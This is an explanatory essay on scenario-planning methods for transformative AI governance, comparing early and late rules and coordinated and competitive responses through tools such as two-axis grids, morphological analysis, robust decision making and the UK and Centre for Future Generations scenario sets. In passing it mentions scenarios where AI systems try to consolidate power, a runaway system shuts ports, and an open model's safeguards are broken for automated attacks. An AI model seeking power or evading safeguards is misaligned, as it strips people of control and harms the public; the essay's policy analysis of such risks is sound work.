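# Scenario planning for transformative AI: early or late governance, coordinated or competing responses

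## What is being compared, and why scenarios are used

Scenario planning is a group of methods for testing a decision against several plausible futures instead of one expected future. Researchers and governments have begun to apply it to transformative AI, because a government must decide now whether to fund an inspectorate, pass a licensing law, open talks with a rival power, or wait, though nobody can say with confidence when the technology will arrive, what dangers it will pose, or who will own it. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe this choice as a dilemma: a government that acts too early may stifle useful work or lock in badly designed rules, and one that acts too late may no longer be able to govern the technology in any meaningful way.

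Whether a policy for transformative AI succeeds depends largely on whether binding rules come before or after the capability they are supposed to control, and on whether the leading companies and states act together or as rivals.

### Transformative AI and superintelligence

Karnofsky introduced "transformative AI" in 2016, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, as a working term for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It means AI whose effect on society would be at least as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition specifies consequences but not the kind of system that produces them, which has caused problems. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*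 (2019) objected that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to. A version written for scenario planners, in *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk*, requires only significant and irreversible changes that reach all of society. This version is easier to apply, but it is broad enough to include electricity.

Superintelligence is a narrower idea, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task. A system could be transformative without being superintelligent. For example, if AI could do most of what a remote office worker does, and employers used it everywhere, the economy might change radically even while the best scientists and negotiators still outperformed it.

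The difference matters to lawmakers because nobody can confirm that a change rivals the Industrial Revolution until it is well under way. A law has to be triggered by something an inspector could test for beforehand, such as an AI system's ability to break into a defended network without human help.

### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A forecast is a claim about what is likely, and later events will be evidence for or against it. For example, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

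A scenario is an internally consistent account of how the future could unfold, and it can be useful without being probable. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios and assigns no probability to any of them. In the one named Take-Off, leading AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and the United States and China neglect safety as they race each other. British government departments are supposed to test their own policies against that scenario to find where they would fail.

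A plan sets out what somebody should do. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, call for an industry-wide pause in frontier development followed by an international agreement.

People often confuse targets, forecasts and scenarios. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) that it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That date is a target, so it is evidence of when such a researcher will arrive only to the extent that one trusts OpenAI to meet its targets. Critics also often score *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, as though it had been a forecast.

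Forecasts and plans also interfere with each other. The AI Futures forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, but the group's plan calls for someone to do so. If governments adopt the plan, the forecast no longer applies. A planner therefore can't take an arrival date from a forecast and then choose a policy to fit it, because the policy may change the date. Scenarios can address this by varying the response as well.

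### How far apart the forecasts are

AI capabilities have risen quickly by the most widely quoted measure. The nonprofit METR estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, for an AI system to complete it about half the time. The Government Office for Science reports that this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It adds that this success rate on software tasks does not imply the same autonomy in other kinds of work.

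METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, moved opinion more than anything else that autumn. Four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI itself. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors go faster. Sam McCandlish,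 an Anthropic co-founder whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work.

Five days later the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward. All its forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would sooner dismiss its whole human research staff and rely on the machines than keep the world's best researchers and have no AI. The history of this group's estimates is instructive:

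- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median date for a lesser milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In mid-August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their timelines had hardly changed. At about that time Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.
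- In November the expected date was 2027. Even the most aggressive version of the August model had given less than a 4 percent chance to an acceleration as large as the one they now inferred from METR's report.

These professional AI forecasters publish their model, and they shifted their forecasts by a year or more in under three months because of new evidence from one company. Any policy timed to their August dates would have needed rewriting by mid-November.

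Others looked at the same autumn and expected slower progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 percent, though "not so far under". On November 18 OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a study of its own research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. The same article reports that the prevailing view, even among those who fear extreme risks, is that such risks are a few years away, not a few months.

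Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using figures OpenAI and Google released on real work inside the companies, he calculates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment in the AI's favour) and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 33 and 41 times greater, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by how long generally skilled programmers take, and a specialist may do the same job up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would not explain the whole gap.

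This should reassure a planner less than the ratios suggest. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take twenty months at the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo adopted in April. Naam accepts that exponential growth closes gaps of this size. His better argument is that between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could handle grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the dates in the fast forecasts are much too early, but five months of data from one company can't show whether it will.

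So current estimates of when AI will take over AI research start at 2027, and the slower forecasts have no agreed latest date. In two of the five British scenarios, AI outperforms humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks in 2030.

### Why not simply use better forecasts

Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that works on AI scenarios, bases its case for scenario planning on the poor record of AI prediction. In a large survey, AI experts contradicted one another and changed their answers with the wording of the question. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus narrowly beat chance according to one analysis, though an earlier analysis of other AI questions found that they did better. Another tournament had domain experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records on other subjects) debate each other for months, but their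 estimates of AI risk did not converge. Convergence Analysis also argues that transformative AI is hard to forecast because forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, and there has been no earlier transition of this kind.

Planners can, however, partly correct for forecast errors that lean in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that most had underestimated it. Superforecasters expected much slower progress than occurred and AI experts expected somewhat slower progress, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. But eighteen months is a short period, and a correction based on it would fail if progress slowed.

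The Government Office for Science's claim that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data" seems too strong for AI. Data from inside one company changed many minds in November, and the evidence that Anthropic redacted would probably narrow the dispute further. But a government has to make some decisions before such data arrives.

Scenario planning still requires probabilities. Convergence Analysis concedes that a policy will usually work in some futures and fail in others, so somebody has to judge which futures are more likely. But scenarios also let planners test a policy against several futures, which a single forecast does not. Zvi says a plan is not good if it presumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it presumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback in case they take longer.

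### Early and late governance

Governance is early when binding rules are in force before AI systems reach the capability the rules are meant to govern. It is late when states adopt the rules only once that capability exists or has caused visible harm. Whether a rule is early or late therefore depends on when the capability arrives. For example, a rule passed and in force in 2028 is early if the dangerous capability comes in 2032 and late if it came in 2027.

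The same statute can therefore be early on one issue and late on another. AI agents have already broken into outside organisations' computers, so a 2027 law's rules on autonomous hacking would be late, while its rules on fully automated AI research would be early if that capability appeared in 2030.

This also means legislators can't know when they vote whether a rule will be early or late. Suppose, for illustration, that a planner assigns a 50% chance to the capability arriving before 2028, 25% to 2028 through 2031, and 25% to 2032 or later. A law that takes effect on January 1, 2028 has a 50% chance of being early. If ratification takes four more years, the chance falls to 25%.

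The relevant date is when the capability first exists anywhere, which may be well before the public sees it. The speed-up that METR measured came from internal models that had finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased. A government that relied on product launches would have dated these models too late.

Winter and Bullock recommend that governments build the capacity to regulate (reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, government testing of models) and hold back heavier rules until the need is clear. This is neither clearly early nor clearly late governance. The measures don't limit the dangerous capability, so by themselves they aren't early governance of it, but they shorten the delay if limits come late, provided that officials are willing to use them.

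### Coordinated and competitive responses

In a coordinated response, the main developers and states follow one agreed set of limits, whether through a treaty, a joint body or matched commitments. In a competitive response, each sets its own pace and precautions, partly in response to its rivals. Endorsing restraint does not count as coordination until the parties follow the same limits. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, as The Indian Express reports, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

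Whether governance comes early or late is a separate question from whether responses are coordinated or competing, and all four combinations are possible. In the invented examples below, AI that can run a whole research laboratory unaided first exists in 2030.

| | Coordinated response | Competitive response |
|---|---|---|
| **Early governance** | In 2028 a US–China treaty capping AI-run research enters into force, and each side inspects the other's data centres. | In 2028 the United States, China and the European Union each enact binding limits, and each keeps them loose for fear of falling behind the others. |
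| **Late governance** | In 2031 a runaway system closes several large ports. By 2032 every state with a leading developer has accepted the same limits. | After the same accident each state regulates its own companies, exempts its military programmes and carries on. |

Real scenarios fit the boxes less neatly. In the British scenario Augmented Growth, allied countries agree on shared safety standards while AI still only matches most people at most tasks. If the standards are binding, this is early governance with respect to superintelligence, but only allies coordinate, and compliance is hard to verify. Take-Off is closest to the bottom right-hand box because a race is under way, the dangerous systems already exist, and any binding limits on them would now be late.

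The choice of model affects which of these boxes an analyst can see. Some studies treat the world as one system. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) analyses finance, infrastructure, capability and governance as interacting parts of a single regime, and argues for steering it before investments and standards lock it in. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) simulates people and AI together with no governance, a baseline level and too much. The simulated world settles into a poor state without governance, and too much governance makes it especially fragile when governance itself suffers a shock. Other studies begin with rival actors. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes a large and growing number of laboratories, companies, states and open-source communities, none of which can coordinate the rest. *The coordination gap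 in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) proposes scenario exercises to find out whose response has to come first for anyone else's to work. An analyst using a one-system model can compare levels of governance and learn which does best, but among rival actors there is no single level to set. Convergence Analysis observes that what is fixed for one actor may be something another can change. A British minister who reads that moderate global governance works best therefore still has to ask what Washington and Beijing would do.

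## Choosing a scenario method and its dimensions

A minister who wants to know how a policy would fare among rival states first has to separate what she can choose from what she can't. Planners call the first levers and the second uncertainties, and every scenario method depends on keeping them apart. In AI governance scenarios, the most common design error is to treat when binding rules are introduced as an uncertainty, although the planner partly decides it.

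### Levers and uncertainties

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, sort the elements of a decision into four groups, each labeled with a letter. X covers the exogenous uncertainties, which lie outside the planner's control, and L covers the levers the planner can use. R covers the relationships that link choices to consequences, often expressed as a computer model, and M covers the measures by which people judge the results. The scheme is meant for deep uncertainty, which *Scenarios Emergent!* (Lempert, 2017) defines as a situation where the parties to a decision don't know, or don't agree on, how likely the possible futures are or how actions lead to consequences.

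A British government deciding whether to legislate on fully automated AI research might fill in the scheme like this (the entries are an illustration):

| Part of the scheme | Entries |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties (X) | When the capability first exists anywhere; how hard such systems are to control; whether Washington and Beijing will accept limits |
| Levers (L) | When to introduce a bill; what test triggers its limits; how many inspectors to hire; what to offer other states in return for similar rules |
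| Relationships (R) | How long agreement takes once talks begin; how rival developers change their pace when Britain acts; how much harm each year of delay allows |
| Measures (M) | Whether the rules bind before the capability exists; how many leading developers they cover; what benefits they forgo |

Suppose the planner had instead listed early or late governance among the uncertainties, and the scenario with early governance had turned out better. The government would learn that it should hope for early rules, but not how to get them.

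Whether governance comes early or late belongs among the results, not the levers, because no government controls all of the timing. A government can choose when a bill goes before Parliament, so that date is a lever. The timing also depends on when the capability first exists and how long rivals take to agree to similar limits, which are both uncertainties.

Each planner has to do this sorting for herself, because one actor may be able to influence what another can only treat as uncertain. Convergence Analysis puts the relationship between general intelligence and agency at one end of the range, as a fixed feature of the world that legislation can't change, and the existence of international safety standards at the other, because it depends on policies that people are pursuing now. A planner who treats such standards as an uncertainty should be able to explain why her own government can't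 influence them.

The measures used to judge a strategy need similar care. Convergence Analysis suggests using "threat models" (accounts of how a catastrophe would come about) and "theories of victory" (accounts of how the world would avoid one), and says that in a theory of victory the risk should ideally keep falling over time. A policy that held the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent a year would look excellent on any measure that stopped in 2035, but the chance of catastrophe over a century would be about 63 percent.

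### Two-axis scenarios

The simplest common method is to choose two uncertainties, pick two extremes of each and describe the four worlds that result. Convergence Analysis gives a slightly larger example, with nine scenarios. It combines Korinek's three timelines for human-level AI (business as usual, about 20 years, about 5 years) with Anthropic's three levels of difficulty in making AI safe.

Planners cross the dimensions because the value of an outcome on one may depend on the other. If safety turns out to be easy, for example, 5 years of preparation might be preferable to 20, even though 20 sounds better when considered alone, because the benefits of AI would arrive sooner. Convergence Analysis contrasts this approach with a study by Hua and Belfield of European competition law, whose variables allowed 486 combinations. Because there were so many, Hua and Belfield tested the law against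 each variable almost entirely on its own, so they could not see most of these interactions. In AI governance the interactions could be large, because early limits may work well if rivals adopt them but badly if rivals use the opportunity to overtake.

Two axes suit a cabinet committee that has an afternoon for the exercise, since people can keep four scenarios in mind. The obvious axes for this subject are early or late governance and coordinated or competing responses. These classify outcomes well but are a poor test of a policy on timing, because the policy helps to determine which scenario occurs. A better grid would cross when the capability arrives (2029 or 2035, say) with how rivals behave (they match British limits or exploit them). The planner would then test an early bill and a late bill in each of the four scenarios.

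Even the better grid cannot represent a rival that ignores the limits until an accident and then accepts them. It also leaves out every factor that isn't on an axis.

### General morphological analysis

General morphological analysis keeps more factors in play. The analyst lists the factors and the values each can take, then goes through the values two at a time and decides whether both could hold in the same world. Every combination that contains an impossible pair drops out. Here is an invented example, in which alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that their developers intend:

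| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Timing of binding rules | Before the capability; after it; none by 2040 |
| Actor structure | One treaty body that licenses every leading developer; two rival blocs; many rival states and companies; one dominant developer |
| Pace of AI | Slow; steady; fast |
| Difficulty of alignment | Easy; moderate; hard |

These values give 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations. The number of pairs to check is smaller:

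- timing with actor structure, 12
- timing with pace, 9
- timing with alignment, 9
- actor structure with pace, 12
- actor structure with alignment, 12
- pace with alignment, 9

That makes 63 pairs, or about two hours' work at two minutes each. One pair is contradictory, since a treaty body can't license every leading developer in a world with no binding rules. Ruling out that pair removes 9 combinations (three paces times three levels of difficulty) and leaves 99.

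Where a pair includes something the planner can influence, only a logical contradiction justifies striking it out. The pair "rules before the capability" and "fast pace" should therefore stay, even though treaties take years. Striking it out would remove another 12 combinations and leave 87, but it would also assume that governments won't achieve the pair. That would be difficult, but they could try by starting now.

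Checking pairs also misses contradictions that appear only when three values are combined. Early rules may be compatible with fast progress and with many rival developers, yet all three together may be very hard to imagine. The example contains 135 triples to check, which is more than the number of full combinations, so at this size the analyst might as well read through the combinations that passed the pair check one by one.

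Larger studies can't rely on unaided reasoning, which Convergence Analysis says can handle only around four to six factors. It describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 factors and a total of 47 values, giving 15,116,544 possible combinations. Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts about each factor and used a computer to find four scenarios that captured the main clusters of answers. Convergence Analysis points out that such scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the experts' forecasts. Distrust of those forecasts was a large part of its case for scenario planning.

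For timing and rivalry, the method's main strength is that it makes analysts consider awkward combinations, such as early rules among hostile states. Its weakness is that it doesn't show how each combination came about. "Rules after the capability" could describe a law that followed an accident, followed a rival's breakthrough, or took ten years to pass, and these call for different policies.

### Branching narratives

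Unlike a grid, a branching narrative shows the order of events. It has one opening, which leads to an event that could go more than one way, and a separate continuation for each outcome. Dates in the story help with questions of timing. The narrative can also show each company or state reacting to what the others have just done, which a grid can't.

One weakness of a written scenario is that its writers decide how everyone reacts. If they write that Beijing answers an American pause with its own, the story will read smoothly, but that isn't evidence that Beijing would do so. Role-playing games reduce this problem by giving each actor a separate player. Five events with two outcomes each lead to 32 endings, so writers develop only a few and choose the outcomes of the remaining events themselves. Lempert and his colleagues also noted that people are drawn to stories that turn on one dramatic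 event and neglect those in which small changes accumulate. For example, a story about a laboratory breach is easier to remember than one about an inspectorate that loses a tenth of its staff every year.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making grew out of an argument at RAND about combat simulations. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falklands, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined because they thought the simulations provided insight, not predictions. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Lempert, Popper and Bankes of RAND, describes a way to use models that can't predict. The analyst tries to refute a strategy by having a computer search for plausible futures in which it fails. The book calls the combination of one such future with one strategy a "scenario".

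RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a four-step cycle. Participants structure the decision, generate many cases, look for clusters of cases that expose a policy's weaknesses, and weigh the trade-offs. They repeat the cycle until they settle on a strategy. Lempert says the method uses thousands to millions of model runs, and cites a regional transport plan for the Sacramento area as one tested this way.

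In a small example with invented numbers, a government can start work on a binding agreement in 2027 or 2030. Reaching agreement takes one year or four, and the dangerous capability first exists in 2029, 2032 or 2035.

| Start, and time to agree | Rules in force | Capability in 2029 | Capability in 2032 | Capability in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, one year | 2028 | Early | Early | Early |
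| 2027, four years | 2031 | Late | Early | Early |
| 2030, one year | 2031 | Late | Early | Early |
| 2030, four years | 2034 | Late | Late | Early |

Starting in 2030 fails in three of the six cases, while starting in 2027 fails only when agreement is slow and the capability comes in 2029. Knowing these conditions is more useful than counting the failures, because the planner can look for something that would help in that case, such as domestic limits that apply while the talks continue.

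The counts are not probabilities, and someone who is sure the capability will arrive in 2029 should expect a 2030 start to fail whatever the counts are. Lempert, Popper and Bankes advise anyone who uses probabilities to check how much those probabilities would have to change to alter the conclusion. On this table's single measure, no probabilities would favour waiting, because the 2027 start is never worse. Some might if the planner added a second measure, such as the harm done by rules written before anyone understood the technology.

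Rivals appear in the table only as a source of delay, which is much too simple. Suppose British action alarmed a foreign developer into hurrying, bringing the capability forward from 2032 to 2030. Rules that came into force in 2031 would then be late instead of early. A serious model has to include an account of how rivals respond, but nobody has a tested one. Analysts can run the model several times with different assumptions (rivals match the limits, ignore them or exploit them), although Lempert, Popper and Bankes concede that varying a model's structure is harder to automate than varying its numbers.

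Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous on problems like climate change. But climate planners can draw on well-tested physics. In AI governance, even a million model runs would mostly reflect the modeller's guesses about how states behave, so a small model whose guesses are easy to see is probably more useful than a large one.

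Robust decision making also treats strange futures differently than morphological analysis does. Lempert, Popper and Bankes think it safer to include some impossible futures than to leave out one that later matters, and they would remove a doubtful future only after it has proved important to the result. A planner can follow this advice in a morphological study by listing the pairs struck out only because they seemed implausible, and testing the chosen policy in worlds that contain them before recommending it.

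### The Centre for Future Generations: pace and concentration

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote *The future of AI* to give policymakers a varied set of futures for testing their plans. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, are built on two axes. The first is pace, or whether AI automates its own research and improves rapidly or levels off into narrower products. The second is concentration, or whether one dominant actor leads advanced development or several compete.

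| Scenario | Endings | What differs between them |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem | Whether a last, huge training run disappoints or succeeds |
| Big AI | The agent economy; Silicon blackmail | Whether digital workers drive growth, or a few firms gain a hold that governments can't challenge |
| Diplomacy | Licensed utopia; Unstable pause | Whether progress stays controlled or competition revives it |
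| Arms race | Hot war; Multipolar world | Whether rivalry leads to an invasion of Taiwan or to a long standoff |
| Take-off | The cognitive revolution; Loss of control | Superintelligence arrives in both, and in the second AI systems try to consolidate power |

The Centre for Future Generations has five scenarios, one more than two axes with two values each would give, because the axes are mainly a guide for readers and the scenarios came from a longer process. According to the Centre's account of its method, the team began with 25 factors and cut them to nine, each with a yes or no answer, which allows 512 combinations. The team struck out pairs and triplets of values that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the remaining combinations into about ten main narratives, and revised these with a panel of 20 experts from outside the AI industry. Scenarios with a similar start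 share the same opening text until they diverge, so the finished product combines morphological analysis with branching narrative.

One of the nine factors is governance. The answer is yes if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, adopt a binding framework that restricts AI development above some threshold. The factor has no date, so a treaty signed two years before automated AI research gets the same answer as one signed two years after it. The Centre also considered public hostility to AI and the possibility that a company crosses one of its own safety thresholds without protection in place, but left both out because they mainly make other events, including a treaty, more or less likely. This is reasonable if the aim is a short list of independent factors, but it omits pressures that would help determine when a treaty is signed. For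 a reader in Brussels, the treaty factor also combines something the EU controls with something uncertain, since the EU can decide whether it signs but not whether the United States or China does.

The written scenarios include dates again, and in them rules tend to follow harm. The clearest case is "Decentralised mayhem", in which a fictional American company, OmniAI, releases a powerful model in late 2027 whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Civil society groups ask for regulation, but governments decline because open models are useful in public services. In December a research group breaks the model's safeguards, and automated attacks spread to retailers and town councils. By mid-2028 the United States, the EU and China have hurriedly passed matching laws against publishing models above a certain size. The response is late but coordinated on that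 one point, and it can't recall the models already in circulation.

The story branches on whether a training run succeeds, before the governments refuse to act in late 2027. That refusal is a fixed part of the plot, although it is the point where a minister would have had a choice. Anyone using Decentralised mayhem to compare early with late governance would need to add a branch there, in which some or all of the governments legislate before the safeguards fail.

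The Centre ruled out a US–China arms race without automated AI research, reasoning that AI would probably not become an urgent enough security matter without the rapid gains such research brings. This exclusion covers a quarter of the 512 combinations. It is open to doubt, because governments can race towards a capability they only expect, and early governance would have to come about before that capability arrives.

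Another exclusion removes worlds that combine a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no treaty. The Centre defines a front-runner as a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, and a narrow lead as an American advantage of less than a year. Under those definitions, all three conditions can hold only if the front-runner isn't American, so the exclusion removes worlds in which a Chinese developer is at least a year ahead and there is no treaty. The Centre seems not to have intended this, since its explanation describes the narrow lead as at least a year. Anyone who borrows the scheme should recheck each exclusion against the definitions.

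The concentration axis describes how many actors lead, not how they behave towards each other. Several competing companies could all obey one treaty, for example, and a single dominant company could defy every government. The best material on coordination therefore comes from comparing Diplomacy with Arms race, a pairing that the axes don't suggest. The political response differs between these two scenarios, but the technology is nearly the same. The automation of AI research follows the same course in both until 2027, and the Centre starts both with training runs that grow 3.25-fold a year.

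### The UK's AI Scenarios 2030: capability and cooperation

The Government Office for Science built its first set of scenarios in 2023 from five uncertainties. Taking two extremes of each gave 32 combinations. Morphological analysis and a related exercise cut these to 13, and experts then voted for the five they judged most varied and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office separated labour displacement from AI adoption, making six uncertainties, and scored each from 1 to 5. The other four are capability, distribution and access, security, and global cooperation. The office also wrote one entirely new scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance the risks with more opportunity.

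The five scenarios fall into three trajectories, in which AI progress has slowed by 2030, continued or taken off.

| Scenario | Trajectory | Capability score | Cooperation score | Governance and rivalry in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slowed | 1 | 3 | Governments increasingly use trade controls |
| Open Frontier | Slowed | 1 | 2 | Western rules have little hold over the leading Chinese systems |
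| Augmented Growth | Continued | 3 | 5 | Allies share safety standards, with partial compliance |
| Transformation Economy | Continued | 3 | 1 | Many countries depend on foreign AI and have little bargaining power |
| Take-Off | Taken off | 5 | 1 | An arms race as tense as the Cold War |

The office avoided the common error in one important respect by leaving out any intervention by the UK government, so that departments could add their own policies and see what changed. The scenarios rightly include other countries' policies, which are uncertainties for the UK government. But they don't exclude UK policy entirely. In Augmented Growth, the allies that establish shared standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which the UK belongs. A department testing a proposal to join such standards would therefore be using a scenario that already assumes the UK has joined.

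Governance timing has no axis of its own and is reflected mainly through cooperation. The scores describe 2030, so they don't distinguish a standard adopted in 2027 from one adopted in 2029. The text of Augmented Growth gives a little more detail about timing, since countries in that scenario are moved to cooperate by earlier incidents of misuse and malfunction. The standards therefore come late for the systems that caused those incidents, even if they come early for superintelligence.

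The cooperation score also combines conflict, trade, governance and military competition in one number. At the bottom of the scale, rivalry leads to conflict and disrupts supply chains. At the top, countries agree on governance standards while military competition continues. Transformation Economy and Take-Off both score 1, but the problem in the first is economic dependence on foreign suppliers, and in the second it is an arms race. A safety treaty might be achievable in only one of them. The scale also can't represent hostile states that each pass strict laws at home, because it doesn't cover national rules made without international agreement.

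The most serious gap is that the only scenario with a capability score above 3 has the lowest possible score for cooperation. A minister therefore can't use the set to find out how a policy would perform if AI surpassed human experts and the major powers agreed on limits. That world is possible according to the office's own evidence, in which very capable AI could drive an arms race but could also mobilise cooperation. The document does include universal support for industry safety standards, as an example of an unexpected shock. A planner could fill the gap by keeping the technology of Take-Off, raising cooperation to 3 or 5, and writing down what would have had to happen, and by when.

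Departments are free to make such changes, and the Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted the set. It kept the three scenarios with advanced AI and treated high capability as given, because it saw the real question as how the health system would deploy and govern the technology. It redefined global cooperation as whether the UK builds or buys its AI and how much influence the UK has over international standards. Part of the redefined uncertainty is therefore a policy choice, since the British government largely decides whether to build or buy.

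## Global-systems scenario analyses and what they assume about who acts

The 2026 British scenarios give the whole world a single score for cooperation. A global-systems scenario analysis goes much further by modelling the world as one connected system and treating governance as a property of the whole, either as a number in the equations or as a storyline such as "nations cooperate". Environmental researchers have done such analyses since the early 1970s, and several recent ones include advanced AI.

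Global-systems scenario analyses can show how the effects of a delay spread through a large system over decades, but most of them leave out the governments and companies that would have to act. Before relying on one, a planner should check who makes the decisions in it, what changes if governance comes later, and whether a rival can break a limit that others keep.

### Stocks, flows and feedbacks

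A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as the world's population or its computing capacity for AI. Flows add to the stock or drain it. For example, installing new chips adds to computing capacity, and scrapping old ones reduces it. A feedback is a loop through which a stock affects its own flows. Income from AI services pays for more chips, which bring in more income, so capacity tends to grow in proportion to its size. But more capacity also raises demand for electricity, which pushes up power prices and discourages further chip purchases.

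Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing capacity and that capacity grows by 50 percent a year. Governance is represented by one number, the lower growth rate of 20 percent that rules impose everywhere at once. If the rules start after two years, the world has 467 units after six years. If they start after four, it has 729, which is 56 percent more. The gap stays at 56 percent for as long as capacity grows by 20 percent a year in both cases.

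### World3: a world without governments

In *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) used this approach to study population, industry, food, resources and pollution up to a century ahead. They wrote the book for the Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, officials and business people. Their model, which became known as World3, has one population with average characteristics, one resource that stands for all nonrenewable resources, and one class of long-lived pollutant.

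Many feedback loops connect these stocks. If population rises and nothing else changes, there is less food per person, more people die, and population falls again. In another loop, a shortage of food leads people to invest in tractors and irrigation, which raises food production. Some links act only after long delays. Families want fewer children as incomes rise, but Meadows and colleagues estimated that this adjustment could take a generation or two. The book's closing pages, reprinted in Mainstream Weekly, illustrate such delays with Mexico, whose population would keep growing even after its birth rate had fallen to replacement level.

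The World3 model contains no actors who make choices. *The technosphere in Earth system analysis* (Donges, Lucht and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a deterministic system with no planner. To test a policy, modelers change a relationship in the model and run it again. To represent more recycling, for example, they lower the amount of new resources each person uses.

World3 is most informative about timing. In one run, the researchers introduced a group of policies in 1975 and the world settled into a lasting equilibrium. P2P Foundation's *Stabilized Run to Global Equilibrium* quotes the economist Steve Keen, who points out that no single policy was enough to achieve this. Another run, listed on the website Resilience, delayed the policies until 2000. The equilibrium did not last, and food and resource shortages appeared before 2100.

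World3 has no national boundaries or political processes, so it cannot represent a rival defecting. A country that ignored the policies and kept building factories could appear only as a slightly weaker policy for the whole world. Meadows and colleagues wrote that if "the world's people" decide to seek equilibrium, starting sooner improves their chances, but they admitted that they could say very little about the practical steps to reach it.

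The World3 modelers left so much out because they wanted to learn how the system behaves in broad terms (whether it grows, levels off or collapses). They thought people could ask about individual nations more sensibly once they understood the overall limits. Donges and colleagues report that World3 has simulated the world's actual resource use and pollution since the early 1970s remarkably well. This is good evidence for the model's account of continued growth, but much weaker evidence for its equilibrium runs, because no one put the 1975 policies into effect.

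### Storylines and regional rivalry

The Global Scenario Group, an international team that the Stockholm Environment Institute and the Tellus Institute convened in 1995, brought politics in through storylines. In *Branch Points* (1997), the group sorted the world's possible futures into three families with two variants each:

- **Conventional Worlds:** Present institutions and values persist. Markets lead in one variant, called Reference (the group later renamed it Market Forces), and governments coordinate social and environmental reforms in the other, called Policy Reform.
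- **Barbarization:** Crises overwhelm institutions. Order breaks down altogether, or elites retreat into protected enclaves and control everyone else by force.
- **Great Transitions:** Values change along with institutions. People turn to small self-reliant communities, or build a more equal global civilisation.

The group's later essay, *Great Transition* (2002), did discuss who might act, naming intergovernmental bodies, transnational companies, civil society organisations and an engaged public. But these categories are broad, and the writers decided what each would do. The storylines treat selfish behaviour as a trait of a whole world, as when elites everywhere build fortresses, so they don't show what happens when one power defects and the others don't. Delay matters because a Market Forces world may slide into Barbarization if its crises grow faster than its institutions can respond,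 but the storylines don't give planners a deadline for avoiding this.

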